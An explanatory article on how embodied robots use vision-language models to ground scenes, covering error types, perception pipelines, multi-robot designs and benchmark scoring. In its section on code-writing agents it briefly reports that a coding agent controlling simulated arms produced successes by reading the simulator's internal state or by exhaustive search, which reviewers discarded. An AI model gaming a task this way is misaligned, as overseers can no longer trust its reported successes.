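# How embodied agents perceive scenes with vision-language models: grounding, failures and measurement

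## What a vision-language model does for a robot, and what grounding means

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption, an answer to a question, a pair of coordinates or computer code. Chatbots that answer questions about photographs are a familiar example. Robotics researchers use the same models inside embodied agents, which are systems that observe and act through a physical or simulated body. In *Embodied AI Agents*, Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) count animated avatars and smart glasses as embodied agents along with robots, but exclude remote-controlled drones because they make no decisions of their own.

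A VLM is useful to a robot because it can connect instructions given in words to the pixels from the robot's camera. To clear a table, for example, a robot has to work out which patches of colour are dishes, where they are and whether the soup bowl is empty. A VLM can produce all of that as text from a camera image, but the text will be fluent whether or not it is right, so grounding matters. Grounding means tying a word or statement to the object, place or state in the scene that it refers to. A grounding error is a statement, point or action that does not match the scene it is meant to refer to.

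Suppose two robots have to clear a table. Robot A stands on the south side, facing north, and robot B stands opposite, facing south. A tall cereal box stands in the middle of the table with a cup just north of it, so the box blocks A's view of the cup but not B's. A plate lies at the west end and a soup bowl at the east end. The robots' instruction is to put the dishes in a tub and leave the box.

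### From pixels to words and coordinates

Most VLMs have three parts, which Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. An image encoder cuts the picture into small squares called patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. A projector, a small network, converts each patch vector into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted patches and the question as one sequence and processes the patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings". A token is a word or a piece of one, and its embedding is the vector that represents it. If x is the image, E the encoder and P the projector, the converted patches are Z = P(E(x)), and the model computes the probability of an answer from the sequence [Z; question]. It generates the answer one token at a time, each conditional on the image, the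 question and the tokens before it. Vo's (2026) textbook, *From Pixels to Prompts*, summarizes this process as encoding, reasoning and decoding.

Some models drop the visual encoder and feed projected image patches straight into the language model, which then has to learn visual features from raw pixels. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies these designs.

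Patch size limits how much detail reaches the language model. In most of the models that Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes, the encoder splits the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and merges them in blocks of three by three, so each visual token covers 48 by 48 pixels. Depending on the setting, an image may use at most 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens, and software resizes the picture to fit. Say B's camera delivers 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and the cup is 60 pixels wide. With 1,120 tokens, the cup is a little wider than one token. With 280 tokens, the software shrinks the image to 1,056 by 576 and the cup to 33 pixels, so the cup's tokens also cover whatever stands beside it. The loss in accuracy depends on the task. When Google DeepMind cut the limit from 1,120 to 280 tokens, the largest Gemma 4 model's score fell from 92.0 to 82.8 on InfographicVQA, a test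 of reading dense graphics, but only from 76.9 to 75.8 on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with pictures.

MMMU-Pro scores barely changed, possibly because a model can answer many such questions with little use of the images. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues added an image encoder and a trained projector to GLM-5.2, a large language model without vision, and ran it on MMMU-Pro. It scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them (a text-only baseline), where random guessing gives 12.2%. Similarly, a model that has never received B's picture can still correctly guess that a table with a cereal box on it has a cup.

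The useful output for a robot is often a position. The prompt in *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) gives the model an instruction and an image and asks for a single point, with x and y as whole numbers from 0 to 1000. An answer of (500, 400) on B's image means pixel (960, 432). The prompt also includes the rule "do not return null or empty values" and requires the model to commit to the most likely object. This is reasonable for scoring, but a model that followed the prompt when given A's image and asked for the cup would return a point on something other than the cup.

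Models can also output coordinates in forms other than text. *GroundingPI* (2026), a model built for locating things, adds 1,000 coordinate tokens to its vocabulary. *Pointing-VLA* (2026) drops text coordinates on the grounds that software has to parse the string back into pixels and may end up with no usable coordinate to send to the robot. Either way, a pixel is only a location in an image, and developers have several ways to turn that location into an arm movement.

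### The loop, and what a camera leaves out

An embodied agent needs more than one image and one answer to clear a table, so it works in a loop. The camera takes an image, the software picks an action, the robot carries it out, and the camera takes another image of the changed table. Researchers call a test closed loop when each action changes what the agent observes next.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give the loop its standard mathematical form in *RoboARC*, a set of simulated robot puzzles. At step t the world has a state s_t, which includes the position of every object and every robot joint. The robot gets an observation o_t, which depends on the state but may contain much less. It chooses an action a_t from the instruction and its history (o_0, a_0, ..., o_t), and physics produces the next state. The robot succeeds if it reaches a goal state without passing through a forbidden one.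 Partial observability means that no single observation shows everything the task depends on.

At the table, the state includes the cup, but A's observation does not. Improving the model that processes A's image will not change that. A has to move its camera, shift the box, or get the information from B. From the same image, A could correctly report "no cup is visible from here" or make a grounding error by reporting "there is no cup on the table."

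Extra cameras on one robot serve the same purpose. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives an example in which a robot must move a packet of biscuits from a basket to a shelf beside a blue bowl, and no single camera shows enough to tell whether it has succeeded. A single view also leaves depth unclear, since a small cup nearby and a large cup further away can look alike. In *Seeing Across Views* (2025), the performance of GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, fell by about 19% on judging distances when it had one view instead of several.

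### Left of what?

An agent's onboard camera gives an egocentric view, and a model that works from its images tends to give positions relative to that camera. If somebody tells both robots to take the dish on the left, A faces north, so it goes for the plate to the west, while B goes for the bowl. Both identify the dishes correctly, but they use different reference frames, meaning different origins and directions for describing a position.

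*Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) makes the same point with the example of a waiter. When a guest asks for the wine "on your right", the waiter can find it from his own viewpoint. When a bartender asks for the beer "on my right", the waiter has to work out the bartender's viewpoint. The second request is allocentric, meaning that it defines positions by something other than the observer's own viewpoint. The paper argues that the camera image interferes with such requests, because an object on the left of the picture biases the model towards "left" even when the question is about the right-hand side of a man facing the camera.

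A shared map is the usual way out. Put the origin at the table's south-west corner and measure in metres, east first and then north. If B stands at (0.6, 1.2), faces south and has the cup 0.7 m straight ahead, the cup is at (0.6, 0.5). In general,

map position = robot's position + the object's offset, rotated by the robot's heading.

The robots can now exchange positions without ambiguity about whose left they mean. However, the formula's accuracy depends on how well the robot estimates its own position and heading. If B's heading is wrong by 10 degrees, the cup's position on the map is off by about 12 cm, which is more than the width of the cup, so A would reach for it and miss.

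### The kinds of error

The table below lists names for the ways a robot's information can fail to match the scene. The last two rows are included for contrast, because in those cases the information is right.

| Kind of error | At the table |
|---|---|
| Missing an object | The cup is in plain view of B, and B's list contains only the box, the plate and the bowl. |
| Inventing an object | B's list includes a spoon. The table has none. |
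| Wrong state | The bowl still has soup in it, and the list gives it as empty. |
| Wrong place | The list puts the plate 20 cm from where it lies, or the cup beside the box instead of behind it. |
| Wrong identity across views | Both robots list the cereal box, and the combined list has two boxes. |
| Wrong own position | B's picture and labels are fine, but B's heading is off, so all its objects shift on the map. |
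| Out-of-date memory | B has put the cup in the tub, and A's list still has it behind the box. |
| Bad plan | The list is right, and the plan stacks the plate on top of the full bowl. |
| Failed movement | The list and plan are right, and the cup slips out of the gripper. |

Researchers can study several of these failures with still images. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides image errors into ten kinds, including objects that are not there, wrong colours or materials, and wrong relative positions. Tests made of single images will not detect an agent mixing up objects between views, losing track of its own position or relying on old information, because these failures arise only with a second viewpoint, a body or the passage of time.

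An object that a robot fails to perceive can later cause its planning to fail. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system that turns what it perceives into a symbolic description and plans from it. The system did not recognise a fork that blended into the tabletop unless the camera came close. When the fork was missing from the description, even a sound planner could not make a plan that used it.

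Memory can fail even when every past observation was correct. *Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated manipulation tasks, includes one in which the robot must track a workpiece under a cover while the covers change places. Looking up an old image doesn't help, because it shows where the cover used to be. None of the nine systems tested in November 2026, including one built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ever completed the task. The task also requires lifting the covers, so clumsy handling may account for some of the failures.

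One way to tell a perception error from a bad plan is to ask whether the plan would have succeeded if the scene had matched the robot's description. If so, the description was at fault. Otherwise, the plan was. If both were right and the object still ended up in the wrong place, the movement failed. Published categories do not always separate these cases. *Guardian* (2025), a system for detecting robot failures, has only two types of error. A planning error is a wrong breakdown of the task into steps, and an execution error is a step that fails. Choosing the wrong object counts as a planning error, even though a robot might do so because it mistook a bowl for a cup.

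### Why a success rate mixes them together

If the robots finish and the cup is still on the table, the score is zero, and the cause could be in any row of the table above.

A success rate averaged over many attempts does not show which step needs improvement. If a robot describes the scene correctly in 50% of attempts, plans correctly in 90% and moves correctly in 80%, and these are independent, it succeeds in 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 36% of attempts. A robot that describes correctly in 90%, plans correctly in 50% and moves correctly in 80% also succeeds in 36%, but its weakest step is planning rather than description. A success rate can also make perception look better than it is. If B's gripper misses the plate by 3 cm, the next image may reveal the miss and a second try may work, so the attempt counts as a success despite the grounding error.

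Multiplying a model's success rates on two abilities does not always predict its success on tasks that need both. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.7% of the time on tasks that stressed memory and reasoning, and 39.0% of the time on tasks that stressed precise or well-timed movement. If the two abilities were independent, it should have succeeded on about 20.5% of the tasks that needed both, but it succeeded on 12.0%. π0.5, a vision-language-action model (one trained to output robot movements directly from images and an instruction), did better than predicted, at 3.6% rather than 0.4%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the combined tasks are not just the separate ones joined together, so GPT-6 Astra's shortfall does not by itself show that it fails at combining the abilities.

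The alternative is to go through the failures one by one and assign each a cause, but the causes depend heavily on the rule used to assign them. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory experiments, uses the first decisive error, the earliest uncorrected mistake after which the attempt could no longer succeed, and explicitly ignores the last visible symptom. Huang and colleagues do much the same. *RoboARC*, by Wang and colleagues, labels what happens in each failed attempt. If a robot mistakes a post for the ring it should grasp, that counts as a perception error. If it gets the shape of a part wrong, RoboARC labels the result instead, either a collision (planning) or a slipping grip (execution). Suppose A judges the cereal box to be thinner than it is and knocks it into the cup. EmbodiedLab's rule would identify the misjudged box as the cause, while RoboARC's would label the failure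 a planning error.

RoboARC's breakdown of failures is weak evidence of how much perception matters. When the robots work from their own sensors, perception accounts for 5% of failed attempts, against 25% for planning and 38% for execution. The seven systems tested, all of which control the robot by writing code, typically located a part to within 1.5 mm but got the worst side of its outline wrong by 13.9 mm, in tasks with clearances of a few millimetres. The outline errors were just as large in successful attempts, so they cannot fully explain the failures. In November 2026 the strongest system, GPT-6 Astra, solved 86% of the tasks with the simulator's full record of the scene and 43% with only cameras and its other sensors. That drop suggests perception matters a good deal more than the 5% figure implies, although the version with the full record also let the system reset the scene and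 try again, and some of the difference must come from that.

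## How perception pipelines are built for one robot and for a team

A perception pipeline is the series of steps that turns camera images into the scene information a robot acts on. Whether anyone can trace a robot's failure to its perception depends on what the pipeline records along the way. Some pipelines save a list of objects that a person can check against the actual scene, while others leave no record except the robot's movement.

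*Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Kayan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three roles for a VLM. As a planner, it receives the images and the available actions and writes the whole plan. As a formalizer, it translates the images into a formal description of the scene, and a conventional planning program finds the actions. As a perceiver, it only describes what one image shows, and other software combines the descriptions and plans. The perceiver did at least as well as the other two in all the paper's tests on stacked blocks. But no role is best everywhere. When *ViPlan* (2025) compared planners with something close to formalizers, one did better in its block world and the other in its household tasks.

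Using a VLM as the planner leaves the least to inspect. Suppose robot B's VLM writes "put the plate in the tub, put the bowl in the tub, stop". The plan would be the same whether the model missed the cup in the image or recognised it but left it out when planning.

### Writing the scene down first

The obvious remedy is to have the VLM describe the scene before planning begins. The description can be prose or a scene graph, which lists objects, their states and the relations between them.

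Huang, Keoliya and colleagues (2025), in *ESCA*, build a scene graph in four steps:

1. A VLM reads the instruction and the image and lists the relevant objects, attributes and relations, for example "cup", "bowl", "empty" and "behind".
2. A detector that accepts phrases draws a box around each object on the list, and a segmentation model trims each box to the object's outline.
3. A third model, SGClip, attaches a confidence to each possible fact. To judge whether the bowl is empty, it scores the bowl's outline against both "empty" and "not empty".
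4. The VLM turns the graph into a short summary, checks it against the image and passes it to the planner.

A person can inspect what each of these steps passes to the next. If the cup is missing from the summary, either the VLM never listed it, the detector drew no box, or SGClip gave it a low confidence. The first step is the weakest because nothing searches for an object that the VLM leaves off the list. Huang, Keoliya and colleagues accept that risk because a full scene graph can make the planner worse. Their planner receives the marked-up images along with the summary, so a wrong plan may result more from the images than from the text.

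The format in which a model describes a scene affects what it misses. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe photographs of stacked blocks as captions and as scene graphs. In one of their examples, the caption described one stack correctly and another very inaccurately. The scene graph listed every block that stood on the table but omitted many facts about which block lay on which.

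A plan written in words can also seem correct to a reader but fail to tell the next stage which object to act on. In Microsoft's *GroundedPlanBench*, a set of robot tasks, one model planned in words and another found the matching place in the image. When the instruction was to put four napkins on a couch, a small Qwen model wrote "napkin on the table" for all four, and the pointing model picked the same napkin every time. GPT-5.2 wrote more specific phrases, such as "top-left napkin", but the pointing model still picked a single napkin. Microsoft instead trained one model to write each action together with a box in the image, so the handover doesn't depend on an ambiguous phrase.

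### Writing a formal problem for a planning program

A formalizer writes its description in a language that a planning program can read, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). PDDL splits a problem into two files. The domain file gives the types of object, the facts that can hold and the actions, with the conditions each action needs and the changes it makes. The problem file gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. In He and colleagues' set-up, the domain file is supplied and the VLM writes the problem file. For the table, the objects are the cup, plate, bowl, box and tub, the initial state includes "cup on table", and the goal is that the cup, plate and bowl are in the tub. The planning program then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

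The formalizer passes only the problem file to the planning program, so the file fully accounts for the plan. This makes the formalizer easier to diagnose than a planner that also receives images. He and colleagues check a problem file at three levels: whether the program can read it, whether the program finds a plan, and whether that plan works from the true starting state. The files from GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B all passed the first check. The second check catches files that lack facts the program needs to find a plan. For example, the program can plan to pick up a block only if the file records both that the block is on the table and that nothing is on top of it, and the models often wrote just one of these facts.

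An omission can pass both of these checks if it is consistent. If the VLM leaves the cup out of both the objects and the goal, the program returns a valid plan for clearing only the plate and the bowl. This case matters because He and colleagues found that models left out true facts more often than they added false ones. No later step can correct the file, because the planning program has no access to the images.

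PDDL facts are normally either true or false, which forces the VLM to commit itself on a bowl it can barely see. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, keep the doubt instead. They ask a question such as "Is the bowl empty?" and read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers "true", "false" and "null", where null means that the image does not settle it. If null is the likeliest answer, the software sets p to 0.5. Otherwise p is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". Each new image then updates the running belief β:

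logit(new β) = logit(old β) + logit(p), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose the belief that the bowl is empty starts at 0.5 and two images in a row give p = 0.8. Each image multiplies the odds by 4, so the belief rises to 0.8 and then to 16/17, or about 0.94. An image with p = 0.5 would leave the belief unchanged. The software collects the most likely states of the scene until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, then looks for one plan that works in all of them. If the threshold is 0.9, the plan must also work with soup in the bowl when the belief is 0.8, but not when it is 0.94.

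The update treats every image as independent evidence. If B takes ten images of the bowl from one spot and the VLM makes the same mistake each time, B's belief in the wrong answer rises to near certainty. The method therefore works best when the robot moves between images.

### Pointing at a pixel and measuring it

A gripper needs a position in metres, and "the cup is behind the box" does not supply one. In the pointing design, the VLM picks a pixel and a depth camera, which measures the distance at each pixel, supplies the rest. If the VLM picks column u of the image, the object's sideways position relative to the camera is

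X = (u − cx)·Z/f

where Z is the depth at that pixel, cx is the column at the centre of the image and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The same formula with rows in place of columns gives the vertical position.

Suppose f is 600 pixels, the centre is at column 320, and the cup is 1.5 m away at column 440. Then X = (440 − 320) × 1.5 / 600 = 0.30 m to the right. If the VLM points 10 pixels too far to the right, X becomes 0.325 m, and a wide gripper can still grasp the cup despite the 2.5 cm error. An error of 100 pixels moves the target by 25 cm, so the robot reaches for the wrong place.

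That calculation assumes constant depth, but depth changes near the edge of an object. A cup 8 cm wide covers 32 pixels at 1.5 m, so a point 20 pixels from its centre misses it and lands on whatever is behind it. If that is a wall 2.5 m away, the formula puts the target at X = 140 × 2.5 / 600 = 0.58 m and a metre too far back. This 20-pixel error moves the target farther than a 100-pixel error would at constant depth.

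The formula gives a position relative to the camera, but the arm needs it relative to the robot's base. *VLM-DEWM* (2026), a system for factory robots, describes how to convert it for a camera on the arm, using the camera's position relative to the gripper, which comes from a calibration, and the gripper's position relative to the base, which follows from the joint angles. If the calibration is off by one degree, the computed position of a target 1.5 m away shifts by 2.6 cm, about as much as with the 10-pixel pointing error, even though the VLM pointed at the right place. A person can tell the two errors apart by drawing the chosen pixel on the image, reading the depth there, and comparing the final position with a tape measure.

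*HITCH* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts similar checks into the robot's own loop. HITCH is a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and checks around a model that make it act as an agent, and it lets a VLM operate a humanoid robot. It marks a point as invalid if the depth camera has no reading there. It also flags a point if the depth varies a lot within the surrounding 5 by 5 pixels, which usually means that the point is on an edge. It then returns the image with the point drawn on it, so the VLM can point again if it missed. The camera's image is 640 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, which gives a focal length of 320 pixels. This wide view makes a cup easier to find, but at 1.5 m a 10-pixel error shifts the point by 4.7 cm instead of 2.5 cm.

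On a robot without a depth camera, a single pixel shows only that an object lies somewhere along a ray, the straight line from the camera through that pixel. *RoMA* (2026) finds the distance using the known height of the surface under the object, a second camera's ray that crosses the first, or the robot's own fingertips as a landmark when they are visible near the object. The median horizontal error was 1.5 cm in simulation, where the software mostly used an assumed surface height.

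That assumption can cause a predictable error. Suppose the camera is 60 cm above the tabletop and the cup is 90 cm away horizontally. If the VLM points at the rim, 10 cm above the table, and the software treats that point as lying on the tabletop, the camera ray meets the table 18 cm too far away. A depth camera would avoid this error.

In all these systems, the VLM picks out the object and geometric methods take the measurements. *VLMs Can Describe, But Not Measure* (2026) argues more generally that the VLM should supply the names and properties of objects, while separate perception tools supply their positions.

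### Calling detectors and depth tools from code

A more flexible design gives the VLM a set of functions and lets it write a program that calls them. At the table, the functions might be `detect("cup")`, `depth_at(u, v)` and `to_robot_frame(point)`. The program can look for the cup, try another camera angle if the detector finds nothing, and measure the cup twice before reaching.

In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) used Anthropic's software for coding agents, unchanged, to control simulated robot arms. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote a Python script, ran it, read the error messages and results, and revised it. The average number of attempts per task ranged from 2 to 26, depending on difficulty. However, the scripts read the true object positions from the simulator, so the results are evidence about planning and debugging and don't show how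 the agent would cope with a detector that mistakes the bowl for the cup. Tsui and colleagues note that pointing and the conversion from camera to robot coordinates could also be tools.

The stages here pass numbers to each other, and a log can keep all of them along with the code that used them. An engineer can rerun one line and see whether the detector, the depth reading or the arithmetic was wrong. The code also exposes some successes that should not count. Tsui and colleagues threw out two, one because the script read the simulator's internal state and the other because it searched exhaustively through final positions. An automated reviewer flagged both, but nobody audited a sample of the rest, so others may have slipped through. Unlike a simulator, a real kitchen can't reset the cup after a bad attempt.

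### Going straight from image to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) skips the written steps and outputs a short run of movements. *Direct Action-Head Injection of A Grounded 3D Point* (Tsai, Jhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, in which a VLM feeds an "action head", a second network that starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a movement. Only vectors pass between the two networks, so if the gripper closes 10 cm to the left of the cup, there is no list, pixel or coordinate to check. The VLA may have located the cup wrongly, or it may have been targeting the plate. The only way to find out is to change the scene or the instruction and watch what the robot does.

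VLAs have two advantages in return. A VLA takes a new image after each short run of movements and corrects itself, while the VLM in *HITCH* spends seconds on each turn and gets no new image until its last command has finished. Training on whole movements also lets the vision part learn whatever the movement requires, including things that nobody thought to put in a scene graph.

VLAs often fail when the scene differs from those in their training data. In tests by Tsai and colleagues from June 2026, π0.5 succeeded on 95.4% of simulated pick-and-place attempts in familiar layouts and on 47.0% when the objects were in new positions. OpenVLA, an older model, fell from 86.6% to zero.

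Several groups try to supply the missing geometry without losing the speed. *See like a Robot* (2026) adds a second picture to π0.5's input, in which each pixel holds its own 3D position in the robot's coordinates. Tsai and colleagues add a single 3D point. Software lifts the target pixel to 3D with the depth image, subtracts the gripper's position, and feeds the result directly into the action head. When the instruction named a different object from the one in training, this raised the success rate of GR00T-N1.6, another VLA, from 31.2% to 77.5%. Writing the same 3D point into the text prompt gave only 38.5%. All the versions used a correct target pixel from the simulator, so the results show what a VLA can gain from perfect pointing. A person can also check the added point, although the action head may still ignore it.

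Two other designs keep readable output but use a single model. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) draws a set of axes on the wrist camera's image and prompts a VLM for a movement along them, which fixed geometry converts into commands for the arm. Li Auto's *ME-VLM* (2026) trains one VLM to perceive, plan, call tools such as object detection, and check the result. Delay is a major objection to such models, but it is falling. On Li Auto's own chip, the time the small version of ME-VLM takes to process its input before it starts to answer fell from 400 to 188 milliseconds.

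So joint training does not rule out readable steps. But a single model does not guarantee that the written step caused the action, whereas a planning program that receives only a file does.

### Remembering what the camera no longer shows

Most tasks need more than one image, so a pipeline has to keep earlier information, most simply in the VLM's own input. In *HITCH*, the VLM receives the full history of images and measurements, so it can use a position it measured several turns ago. After walking, however, the robot has only a rough estimate of how far it has moved, so Lu and colleagues treat the older positions as unreliable and the VLM has to measure again.

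Other systems store the scene outside the model. *VLM-DEWM* keeps a list of 3D points, each with a label and an identity number, that an engineer can read at any time. In *D-VLC*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a system for teams that gives each robot a small map as an image of 640 by 480 pixels, along with short descriptions of rooms and a log of important events. The map stays the same size however long the task runs, which keeps the VLM's input short, but a small object such as a cup on a table appears at most as a marker.

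Any store needs a deletion rule that accounts for what the camera could see. Suppose the shared list has the cup behind the cereal box, but A looks in that direction and finds no cup. The entry should go if B has already put the cup in the tub, but stay if the box is blocking A's view. In the method of Azran and colleagues, the VLM can answer "false", which would lower the belief that the cup is there, or "null", which would leave it unchanged. This covers both cases, provided that the VLM uses "null" correctly.

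### Three ways to connect a team

The simplest team design sends every robot's images to one central VLM, which acts as the planner or the formalizer for the whole team. In principle no information is lost, since the model has all the evidence at once, but the images are large. An uncompressed 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame from B's camera takes 6.2 megabytes. The VLM's input also grows with the team. At Gemma 4's largest setting of 1,120 tokens per image, ten robots add 11,200 tokens each time they all send an image.

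In the second design, each robot runs its own VLM and the robots send each other short messages. A message such as "cup, (0.60, 0.50), from B, 14:03:07" takes 35 bytes. D-VLC uses this design for a simulated team of two drones and a wheeled robot with an arm. The robots exchange task status, pieces of map, places worth exploring and requests for help. Each message names its sender and includes a time index. A drone that finds a closed door, for example, sends the door's location and asks for a robot that can open it. The robots send updates when something changes and never wait for each other. Zhou and colleagues have not measured how much bandwidth this saves.

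The third design stores the VLM's guesses in a graph, which a planner then uses to choose routes. *Training-Free Multi-Agent Cooperative Embodied Search from Uncertain Vision-Language Priors* (Pu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to robots that search a building for several objects. At each step, one VLM receives every robot's panorama and the current graph. It scores how likely each unvisited place is to contain each object, and proposes untried links between places. An optimiser, a program that searches for the best solution under fixed rules, then plans a route for every robot. It first maximises the total chance of finding the objects, counting each object once across the team, and then shortens the routes and avoids doubtful links. Each robot takes one step along a link that the navigation system has confirmed, and the cycle repeats.

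The graph stores a probability for each proposed link and updates it as evidence comes in. For example, suppose the VLM gives a link a 60% chance of existing, and the link's length is typical of confirmed links. With the published settings, the probability rises to 78% at the next update if both ends seem to be in the same area and falls to 39% if they don't. Pu and colleagues could not test this part because every link the VLMs proposed failed the system's validity checks and was removed.

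| | Central VLM | Messages between robots | Graph and optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| What travels | Every robot's images | Short text and pieces of map | Every robot's panoramas, with one move sent back to each robot |
| Delay | Robots wait for the slowest image and for the VLM | No waiting, but a robot may act on old information | Robots move in step and wait for the VLM and the optimiser, which may take up to 30 seconds |
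| When robots disagree | The VLM settles it, usually without a record | Rules keep robots from choosing the same target, but not from holding conflicting facts | Probabilities cover the guesses, while a robot's own detection counts as settled |

These designs differ most in how they handle disagreement. Suppose B reports the cup north of the box, and A, whose view the box blocks, reports no cup on the table. A central VLM might favour either report, and its plan may not show that the reports conflicted. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested models on conflicting views of a stack of blocks. The two open-weight models chose the right view only slightly more often than chance, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more than 90% of the time.

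Messages preserve both robots' reports, but the team still needs a way to handle them. In D-VLC, each robot merges its teammates' latest updates with its own observations. The formulas only add cells to the free and occupied sets, so a spot that one robot marks as free and another marks as blocked ends up in both. In the search system by Pu and colleagues, if a robot looks somewhere and doesn't find an object, the probability that the object is there is set to zero. One robot's missed detection therefore steers the whole team away from the right place.

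The perceiver role of Nguyen and colleagues resolves conflicts between camera views more openly. The VLM describes each view separately, and software splits the descriptions into small weighted claims. An engineer can read every claim, its weight and the reason any claim was rejected. Suppose the front camera shows a blue block that seems to rest on a red one. The side camera shows the blue block on a purple one, which the red block hides from the front, and shows nothing on top of the red block. Each contact has a weight of 2 and each empty space a weight of 1. A contact gets a large bonus if it involves a block whose neighbours are not in dispute, but here both contacts get the same bonus. "Blue on red" and "blue on purple" therefore tie, and the software chooses purple because of the added weight of the empty space above the red block.

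This works well for blocks because a block rests on only one thing and two blocks cannot occupy the same space. A kitchen table needs many more rules. The blocks also have unique names, so matching them across the two views is trivial. With two identical cups 10 cm apart, the robots would have to match them by position, and B's 10-degree heading error, which shifts a cup by about 12 cm, would be enough for them to mistake one cup for the other.

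## Tests on single images with questions, boxes and points

Two robots can match cups across their views only if each robot's VLM has found a cup in its own image. Researchers can check that step without a robot by giving the model a stored image and a question, then comparing its output with an answer from a person or a simulator. These tests are cheap and repeatable, and grasping errors can't affect the results. How much researchers can learn from them depends on the form of the answer and the scoring rule.

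### Turning an answer into a score

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly. A model with 105 correct answers out of 200 scores 52.5%. If every question has four options, guessing yields about 25%, so this model's score is only (52.5 − 25) / (100 − 25) ≈ 37% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

A list of objects is scored on precision, the share of the listed objects that are really there, and recall, the share of the objects really there that are listed. The robots' table holds a cereal box, a cup, a plate and a bowl. If B lists the box, the plate and a spoon, two of its three entries are right, so its precision is 67%. It has found two of the four objects, so its recall is 50%. A model can raise its recall by listing everything that kitchens usually contain, but this will lower its precision.

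Tests usually score positions by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box around the cup is 60 pixels wide and 80 high, and the model draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 40 × 80 = 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,800 + 4,800 − 3,200 = 6,400, so the IoU is 0.5. A wide gripper aimed at the centre of the drawn box would probably still grasp the cup, even though the score looks poor.

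A mask marks every pixel that belongs to an object, and IoU works for masks in the same way. Trouble starts when a model draws a box and the scorer compares it with a mask, as Shan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC-Bench*, do. A round plate fills only 79% of the tightest box around it, so a perfect box scores 0.79. A fork lying diagonally might fill a tenth of its box, and then a perfect answer scores 0.1. *Point-It-Out* (2025) corrects for this by dividing by the best that a tight box could do:

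score = IoU(drawn box, mask) / IoU(tightest box, mask)

With this correction, the tightest box scores exactly 1, whatever the object's shape, but a smaller box can score higher. A box a tenth smaller than the plate in each direction scores 1.07, because it cuts off a little of the rim but a lot of the empty corners.

Point-in-mask accuracy is the share of a model's points that land on the object. If a model gives four points for a cup and three land on it, it scores 75%. A point on the rim counts as much as one in the middle, although a robot may get a false depth reading at the rim. The measure also favours models that output points over those that output boxes. Earlier researchers scored a box by scattering points evenly inside it, so a perfect box around a round plate scores 79%, while a single point on the plate scores 100%.

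*Embodied3DBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) converts the distance x between a predicted point and the true one to a score between 0 and 100, using a curve of the form e^(−αx). If α were 0.01 per pixel, a miss of 20 pixels would score 82 and a miss of 100 pixels would score 37. A score of 50 on such a scale does not mean that half the points were right, so human scores on the same test help in interpreting it.

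### What the models find and what they miss

The answers in the three tests above are boxes, points or paths. *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead, 400 of which concern robotics and spatial planning.

| Test | Input | Required output | Size | Best scores | People's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Bench, May 2026 | A photograph and a description, sometimes with a reference object highlighted or a second view | Boxes and a count, a path, or a yes/no judgement | 6,661 items, 89 model versions | Gemini 3 Pro 54.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.7 | No overall score |
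| Point-It-Out, September 2025 | A photograph and a description or task | A box, points or a path | About 600 items, 14 models | RoboRefer, Molmo and Qwen2.5-VL lead on boxes and points; Gemini 2.5 Pro gets almost 4 out of 5 for paths | None |
| Embodied3DBench, May 2026 | Simulated images and a question | Boxes, points, directions, paths, distances or a choice | About 21,000 items, 13 models | Qwen3-VL-4B 56.5 in the image plane, GPT-5 47.8 in 3D | 74.8 and 61.2 |
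| AgentVQA, robotics and spatial planning, October 2026 | One or more images and a question | One of four options | 400 items, 22 models | Gemini 3.7 Flash 52.5% and 62.5% | None |

None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra, so the scores describe an earlier generation of models.

The models did worst when they had to mark the part of an object that a robot should touch. On EPIC-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.8 at finding objects by basic attributes such as colour and material, but 30.4 at marking the region to use for a task. GPT-5.4 scored 43.8 and 8.7 on the same two tasks. In *Point-It-Out*, the best model scored below 0.4 on questions such as "Where should I push to close the drawer?"

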